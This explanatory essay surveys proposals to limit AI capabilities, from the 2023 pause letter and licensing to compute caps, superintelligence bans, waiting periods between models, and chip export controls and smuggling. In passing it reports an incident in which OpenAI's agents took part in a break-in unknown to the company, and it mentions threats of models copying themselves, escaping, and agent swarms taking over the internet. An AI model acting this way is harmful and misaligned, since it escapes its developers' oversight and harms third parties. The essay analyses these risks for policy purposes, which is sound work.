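Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, proposed a much broader limit in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including work towards machines more intelligent than people. He was encouraged by the American decision in 1969 to renounce biological weapons, and he hoped for similar treaties and for scientists who would refuse dangerous work. But he didn't say at what point research became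 too dangerous or who would stop it. Readers argued about the essay for years, and governments continued to fund all three fields.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who had incorporated xAI two weeks earlier.

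No major developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. The limit would have been hard to apply because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how much computation it had used to train GPT-4, and no accepted test ranked models by "power". That April, Sam Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so the company could have complied for a while without changing its plans and continued to improve GPT-4.

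In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models at the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so he compared studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He is probably right that researchers would have learned little. But they could have used the proposed six-month pause to work on definitions and inspection methods for a later one, which were still missing three years later.

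### Licenses and reporting thresholds

In May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license any AI project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the license of a developer that broke safety standards. The agency would test, for instance, whether a model could copy itself and escape. Altman preferred a threshold based on abilities but thought one based on computing power would be easier to apply.

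In 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman proposed to a Senate committee that the government license developers of powerful AI models. Critics suspected OpenAI of wanting to keep out smaller rivals. Two senators included a licensing body in a legislative framework that September, but Congress never enacted it. By May 2025 Altman had changed his position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. His change of position would have mattered much less if Congress had enacted his proposal in 2023.

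President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report on large models but didn't forbid anything. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to describe their security measures and share the results of their safety tests.

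*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explained how such reporting could grow into a limit. Developers would at first only have to notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they would need approval before starting, as companies already do for rocket launches. Governments would deny large numbers of advanced chips to companies that refused oversight. An international agency would inspect national regulators, and countries without a certified regulatory system couldn't import the chips at all. Withholding chips has an advantage over a fine because a developer needs them before it can break the rule.

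Four months after Belfield's paper, President Trump removed the first step by revoking Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The order's 10²⁶ threshold remains in the three state laws, and a future law could turn it into a limit.

### Bans on superintelligence

Other proposals targeted superintelligence, which nobody had yet built. The term usually means AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) proposed banning its development for 20 years. The plan would also have banned AI systems that improve other AI systems, and systems able to break out of their environments. National regulators would license large training runs, and a treaty would set up an international commission to oversee the limits. No country adopted the plan, but ControlAI, the campaign group behind it, persuaded more than 100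 British parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful AI.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and more than 100,000 other people. The statement doesn't specify a threshold or an enforcer, so they didn't have to agree on either.

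A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) filled in those details with a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It came from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with current methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The cap is about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which Belfield put at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. People could keep using existing models.

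The cap is so low partly because better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. For the same reason, the draft would ban research that makes training more efficient. That ban would be much more intrusive than the cap, because an idea for a better algorithm is harder for inspectors to detect than a hall full of chips. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately, but acknowledged that the political will for it didn't exist.

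### The slowdown calls of 2026

In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, 1,171 employees of frontier developers released a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credited this distinction with attracting people who would never have signed a call for a pause.

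The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's co-founders signed the letter. Some signatories had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries each have an interest in accelerating even if humanity doesn't, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* reported. This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

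In September Amodei went further and called for companies to slow the growth of capabilities now. He argued that AI had begun speeding up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, might take over the internet. That forecast cannot be checked in advance. The company he runs benefits if customers think its products are powerful, but he was also asking for rules that would restrict those products.

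Besides the embedded evaluators discussed earlier, Amodei wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust or other laws got in the way. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and prevent the theft of models, so that a slowdown wouldn't let China take the lead, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

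Rivals' support for the slowdown that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for was weaker than it sounded. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, most of which came from a model that OpenAI never released. Google launched four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

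President Trump resisted calls for more oversight. On 22 September he told the United Nations that AI would be renamed "super intelligence", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a week after the speech Trump signed the Accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but neither measure limits how fast a company may advance.

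### A waiting period between models

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a possible federal law. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine it. The government could block training and internal use as well as release. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

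The most original part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

Suppose automation advances until Halden's newest model can build a better one in ten days. Without a waiting period, Halden could produce about 36 generations a year. A 60-day wait would cut that to five, and a 90-day wait to fewer than four. At the current pace of months per generation, the rule would burden Halden much less, since its staff could keep using the previous model during the wait. Because the limit would impose little burden unless the danger it is meant to address arrives, it should be easier to accept than a pause.

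The proposal doesn't limit how much more capable each generation is. Its effect also depends on which models count as new. If Halden described a powerful model as a minor update to the old one, an official would need access to the training records to prove otherwise.

Anthropic adopted a shorter version for itself, a 14-day wait that exempts safety research and that Amodei said could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. With the ten-day model, a 14-day wait would still allow 15 generations a year. The difference between 14 days and 60 is a fair measure of how much longer Amodei thinks a company can wait when its rivals have to wait too.

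Some safety researchers consider even the longer wait inadequate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected that nobody knows how to test reliably whether a model will become dangerous, so approval might only give a dangerous company an official endorsement. This is a serious problem for the licensing parts of the plan, but less so for the waiting period, which applies regardless of test results.

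Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for the legislation it proposed. He said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was an industry draft from October that would have preempted some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has promised to make the legislation proposed in the essay one of his top priorities and to leave states largely free to go further. Bullock suggested writing the strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

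### The bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote the strictest bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, about the same as for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A company could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution. Halden's managers would find it far harder to treat these penalties as a cost of doing business than a fine.

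The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale do that. The press release announcing the bill, reposted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. This wording is less likely to cover existing products, but it gives Halden's lawyers more to dispute, such as which domains count. Under either wording, officials could confirm a violation only after the system existed. The department would therefore also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which would require finding every copy.

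Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a member of OpenAI's safety staff and an engineer at Google DeepMind. It was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and by early December it had not become law. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Even with Democrats in control of both houses, it would face the same obstacles in the Senate and the White House as the FRONTIER Act.

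Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals to limit AI capabilities. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails exist, with criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Some Republicans are also interested in AI safety. Lau and colleagues reported that a new House caucus on the subject has more than two dozen members and a Republican among its three chairs.

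Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is more modest. It would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain catastrophic incidents. Companies could still build any system they could shut down. The rule would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents but didn't know what they were doing.

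### Why the proposals didn't bind

The table compares the proposals since 2023 on the points where a limit can fail even before anyone breaks it.

| Proposal | Measure | Enforcer | How it deals with foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, 2023 | "More powerful than GPT-4" | None, unless governments stepped in | Asks all laboratories to stop |
| Altman's licenses, 2023 | Abilities or computing power | New US agency | Licenses cover only the United States |
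| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, for reporting only | Commerce Department | Not addressed by the training threshold |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Computing power and banned abilities | National regulators and an international commission | Treaty |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | None | None | Not addressed |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | 10²⁴ operations | Coalition led by the United States and China | Pressure on countries that stay out |
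| Amodei's outline, 2026 | 60 to 90 days between a model and its use on the next | Federal agency | Chip controls, then negotiation |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Above human ability in most domains | New US department | Export controls and a treaty as policy goals |

Later proposals fixed many of the faults in earlier ones. Altman's proposed agency could have enforced the pause proposed in 2023, Biden's order set a computing threshold that officials could check, and the draft treaty included the rival country. But every fix also made a proposal harder to accept. No government has signed the detailed draft treaty, although more than 100,000 people signed a one-sentence statement that gave no details.

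Biden's order ended because the next president didn't want it, and a better design couldn't have saved it either. It already had a clear measure and a department to apply it, and it required little more than paperwork. The companies' unwillingness to stop was just as important in 2023, when most leading developers thought a pause would only help their competitors. By 2026 some of the companies' leaders were asking for a slowdown if it covered everyone. That is a real change, but executives risk little by asking as long as they expect the government to refuse.

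### Arguments against a limit

Slower progress could delay things that people badly want. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI would eventually prevent a million deaths a year, a one-year delay would mean a million more deaths. A particular limit may do much less harm, since existing models would remain available and new drugs would still need years of trials. A 90-day wait is also easier to justify on these grounds than a 20-year ban.

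Opponents also worry about who would have the power to block AI development. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied to Joy that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress across whole fields, and that bans would drive the work underground. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly objected that Amodei's plan covers controlling AI at length but doesn't address how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also expected the largest companies to write the rules and keep others out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, argued that the auditors would come from a network of organizations tied to Anthropic.

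Hot Air's accusation is partisan and overlooks the government agencies that could do the testing, but the concern is harder to dismiss because Anthropic chose a business partner as its first embedded evaluator. A compute cap could also preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began. Legislators can reduce these dangers with published criteria, a right of appeal and auditors the companies don't choose. A narrow limit on a dozen companies needs far less policing than Joy's plan to relinquish whole fields of science.

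The most influential objection in Washington is that China wouldn't stop. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation by the full 90 days, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations. The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies could keep working with their older models, and chip controls might slow China too.

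A permanent ban has no such margin, so its supporters need an agreement with China. Sanders pointed out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their governments' hostility. But inspectors under that treaty could count missiles and watch crews destroy them, while neither the US nor the Chinese government can yet see what the other is training.

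## How a capability limit could be enforced

To enforce a limit on AI, inspectors would need something to count or test, as arms inspectors count missiles. Past proposals have relied on either the computing power used to train a model or the abilities of the finished model.

### Computing power or tested ability

A limit on tested ability targets the danger more directly. If lawmakers fear a model that can break into a power grid unaided, they can forbid models that pass a test of that skill. Halden could test unfinished versions every week during training and stop near the limit, but the same model may become more capable later, when engineers give it tools, memory and more time to work. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that an agent's ability can depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. A limit on tested ability would also give companies a reason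 to test poorly, because they are less likely to find a dangerous skill if they don't look hard for it.

A compute cap lets officials act before training starts, but it could block a huge model that only forecasts the weather and allow a smaller one that specializes in finding software flaws. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are useful as a first filter but not enough on their own. A law could use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which projects must stop.

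### The arithmetic of a compute cap

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose Halden plans a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. Training it would take 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 20% above a cap of 10²⁶. If Halden uses only 15 trillion tokens, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ and the model is legal. The formula fits real models well. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives the same 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for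 each token, and only those parameters count in the formula.

An inspector can check Halden's figure against its hardware. Say Halden reports 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but its records show 20,000 chips running for 200 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in large training runs often reach about 40% of their maximum speed, which would put the total at 1.4 × 10²⁶. Halden could reply that its chips reached only 26%, and the inspector would need detailed logs to prove otherwise.

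A fixed cap also loosens as training methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after two years Halden needs only a ninth of the compute for the same result. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would then permit a model that once took 9 × 10²⁶.

That rate is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the rate was about fourfold a year.

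| Rate of improvement | Erosion after two years | Cap that would be as strict as 10²⁶ was at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed halves every 14 months | 3.3 times | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Three times a year | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Four times a year | 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Compute needed halves every 5 months | 28 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and skills such as hacking may improve at a different rate. Progress could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research.

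Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the cap, and each cut would bring more companies under it. Belfield expected compute thresholds to rise over time instead, so that they cover only the few largest models. A rising threshold makes sense for a reporting duty meant for the leading companies, but it would be a mistake for a limit meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability, because that ability takes less compute to develop every year.

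### Gaining ability under the cap

A company can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of what Halden's large model needs and below even the cap of 10²⁴ in the 2025 draft treaty. According to the Alliance for American Manufacturing, in early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of harvesting data from its AI to train their own systems, and OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so a cap that every country observed would limit it too. But if one country keeps training bigger models, others can follow with a fraction of the computation.

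Developers can also use more computing power when running a model, for instance by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. Ansari suggests, using illustrative numbers, that an ability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that gets many tries. The extra computing costs money on every task, so this way around a cap is less attractive to a company with millions of customers than to a government planning a few cyberattacks.

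None of the thresholds that Ansari reviewed in the EU, the United States and Britain covers the computing used to run models. He rated 20 ways to monitor or restrict it and found that commercial technology already exists for 15. None was adequate against a state running its own models.

Openly released weights are even harder to control. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and no authority can recall every copy. Restricting closed models may also send people to open ones. In June 2026, the US government stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos and Fable 5 to non-US nationals. Gordon (2026) then predicted in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that open models, including Chinese ones, could benefit.

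### From the chip factory to the training run

Frontier training needs a great many advanced chips in one place or in closely linked places, which gives governments several points of control.

| Point of control | What it could contribute | Who would have to cooperate | Who profits by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and their toolmakers | Make advanced chips only for approved designers | TSMC, ASML and a few others, with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan | A factory that fills the forbidden order |
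| Chip sellers | Register each chip and track its owner and location | Nvidia, AMD, server makers and distributors | Sellers who keep the customer, and smugglers |
| Data centers | Report large clusters and admit inspectors | Operators and the countries that host them | A country that attracts investment by asking few questions |
| Cloud providers | Identify customers and report very large jobs | Large and small providers everywhere | A provider that takes customers others turn away |
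| Developers | Announce training runs and keep logs | Every frontier developer | A developer that trains in secret |
| Inspectors | Compare the reports with chips and electricity use | National governments | A government that shields its own companies |

Very few companies operate at the top of this chain. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the nuclear-related goods that an international suppliers' group controls, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. But controls on so few companies can still have gaps. IFP's *The H20 Problem* says that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC helped produce more than three million advanced chip dies for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of American rules.

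Further down, inspectors can ignore small users. At 40% of maximum speed, 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example would take almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 would take about 290 days. Renting that much computing at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $139 million. A cloud provider would notice a customer that large, but it might not know what the customer was computing, or might prefer not to find out.

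Belfield describes one way to detect a secret training run without reading a company's data. An auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which should make companies less worried about their secrets. The method needs a complete register of chips, because the auditor can test only the chips it knows about. Belfield also concedes that his approach would lose much of its appeal if developers learned to train across many scattered sites.

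### Chip controls as a test

The United States has been testing parts of this chain since October 2022, when it began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. The controls are meant to hold back China's AI industry rather than cap the capability of any model, but they restrict a product that is extremely profitable to sell and to own.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips, a common Nvidia model, into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. If one developer gathered a tenth of them and ran them at 40% of maximum speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 44 days.

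The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Public allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them unproven in court. Epoch AI assumed a detection rate with a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade data also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware, but it didn't publish a chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts that estimate to 1.5 million chips if all were Nvidia's B200 model.

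People risk smuggling servers because the profits are large. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so $100 million of servers could yield a profit of $50 million to $100 million. To deter a smuggler with a one-in-four chance of being punished, a fine would have to exceed four times that profit, or $200 million to $400 million, although prison may be a stronger deterrent.

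Inspections have been easy to fool. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress in 2025 about reports that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines before an inspection. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people over servers from the American company Supermicro, and Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* says the indictment describes replica servers set up to deceive inspectors. According to the article, an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and the specific shipments that prosecutors say reached China were worth at least $510 million. The defendants haven't been convicted.

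Chinese developers could also use the chips without smuggling them. An investor quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) explained that the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". A company in Shenzhen could therefore rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia over the internet. In November 2026 the research group Unemployment Labs reported that six open models from four Chinese companies carried numerical traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. Mahadik (2026) points out in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that the traces don't prove anyone broke the law, since the companies may have rented the chips abroad.

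Even so, the controls have had some effect. Buyers wouldn't pay double for smuggled chips if they could easily get good ones at home. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei made about 200,000 of its main AI chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million chips to China that year, mostly weaker versions designed to comply with the controls. Controls like these can make a forbidden training run slower and more expensive, but on this record they can't be trusted to prevent one.

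### Megaspeed and the loosened licenses

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and major Nvidia customer, suggests that the government's reluctance to act can matter as much as smugglers' skill. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks at Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether the company diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the missing chips may have an innocent explanation.

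In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The department didn't add Megaspeed to its blacklist, the Entity List, until 23 November 2026. American officials suspect a former Megaspeed executive of spying for China, an accusation China calls groundless. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

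Other companies besides Megaspeed also benefited from delay. The United States had held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. A government enforcing a compute cap would also be tempted to delay whenever it wanted something else from the country or company that broke the cap.

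Meanwhile, the government had made some sales legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that it would deny licenses to export certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, with case-by-case review. Under the new conditions, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers, and buyers must screen remote users. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the licensing requirements as difficult to audit and enforce.

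By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments. If all the approved chips had arrived, they could have supplied about as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. The government takes 25% of H200 sales, so it could lose money by enforcing a stricter rule.

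### The tightening of late 2026

A rule that took effect on 19 November addresses the rental loophole. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries remote access to more computing power than roughly 760 H100 chips provide. A cluster of that size would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the rule can catch training runs well below a cap of 10²⁶. It also counts linked data centers together, which stops a customer from evading the limit by splitting one large order among them.

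The rule usefully puts the burden of proof on the exporter, which has to find out how the data center checks its customers. If the data center can't or won't supply enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. A data center that withholds information therefore loses the sale, whereas in most enforcement described so far, a company gains by keeping quiet.

Congress may go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require tracking chips' locations or monitoring inventories, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chip-making tools. The defense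 bill hasn't yet passed, and a year earlier Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove a similar measure from that year's bill.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced a Senate committee, the company announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its software for tracking processors. Regulators should remember this example when a developer says a safeguard is technically impossible.

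### Bringing in other countries

A country can cap training on its own territory and refuse to sell chips abroad, but it can't inspect a data center in another country without permission. The international agency that Belfield proposed would check compliance and help members share the technology's benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Each advanced chip would have a number in a register, and random audits would verify that it was still where its owner claimed.

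Belfield would offer countries access to chips in return for compliance, but that offer is attractive only while they can't make their own. Beijing is already reportedly reluctant to buy H200s, and Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls Huawei's progress the best argument against the controls, because keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve. The United States may therefore get more from China by bargaining over chips now than in five years. But Belfield expected institutions like the one he proposes to take years or decades to build. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, algorithms will be 243 times as efficient in five years.

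China and the United States would both have to accept inspection, since neither would trust the other's reports. Inspectors could find the largest sites fairly easily by their buildings and power lines. But a cluster of 10,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁶ operations in 290 days, might draw only about 14 megawatts and would look like many ordinary data centers. The two governments would so also need a trustworthy count of chips, and any count would miss the smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips rented abroad, but warned that the number could be far off.

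### Koonin's case against controlling development

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former official in the US Department of Energy, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that no such system could work. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but he thinks they can't control the development of more capable systems, for three reasons.

Koonin's first point is about verification. Inspectors can find the uranium, reactors and enrichment plants that nuclear programs need, but AI needs commercial chips and published methods, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. Koonin writes that training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast.

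Koonin is right about that model. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of 10²⁶. A frontier run has a physical chokepoint because it takes far more chips, and their supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. But this reply to Koonin gets weaker as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a run the size of his example will match the capability of today's 10²⁶ model in about two and a half years. A cap on compute can therefore provide a delay, but it would be unwise to count on it for much longer than that.

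The traces in Chinese models add a little to this reply, because they revealed which family of chips had trained the models and roughly how many chips were used. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes that this way of identifying chips works only on published weights and depends on the software used in training. A developer that knew about the method could probably hide the traces.

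Koonin's second reason is that countries keep agreements only while doing so serves their interests, and advanced AI brings military as well as economic power. He argues that open societies would comply visibly while authoritarian ones cheated. He also argues that banks submit to supervision because they need charters and access to the central bank, whereas an AI developer could move abroad or publish its model. But developers depend on advanced chips in much the same way, and the November rule applies to data centers worldwide. That dependence gives the US government power over a company that moves to Brazil, for example, but much less over the Chinese government.

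Koonin's argument about self-interest between states is harder to answer. In a companion paper that Koonin cites, Niall Ferguson draws on the history of nuclear arms control to argue for a rapid détente between the United States and China. Koonin grants that nonproliferation slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and a delay in AI could help a lot if researchers used it to make AI safer. But the nuclear agreements came after two cities had been destroyed and both superpowers had seen what they stood to lose. Neither the United States nor China has comparable evidence about AI, and each may still believe that it can win the race safely.

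His third reason builds on the objection that a limit would delay AI's benefits. Giving up better AI might deprive a country of cancer treatments, unlike giving up nuclear weapons, and Koonin doubts that any government could keep asking its doctors, farmers and programmers to wait. Again, a short delay is easier to defend than a long ban.

Koonin would instead have frontier developers keep detailed safety records for a government body to examine in confidence, and he wants public funding for research into how models work internally. He would also seek narrow international agreements on uses such as designing biological weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. These agreements would be easier to defend politically than a general cap, but they would be hard to verify for the reason Koonin himself gives. A general-purpose model that helps design vaccines may also be able to help design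 a pathogen, and an inspector can't tell from the chips which of the two its owner is using it for.
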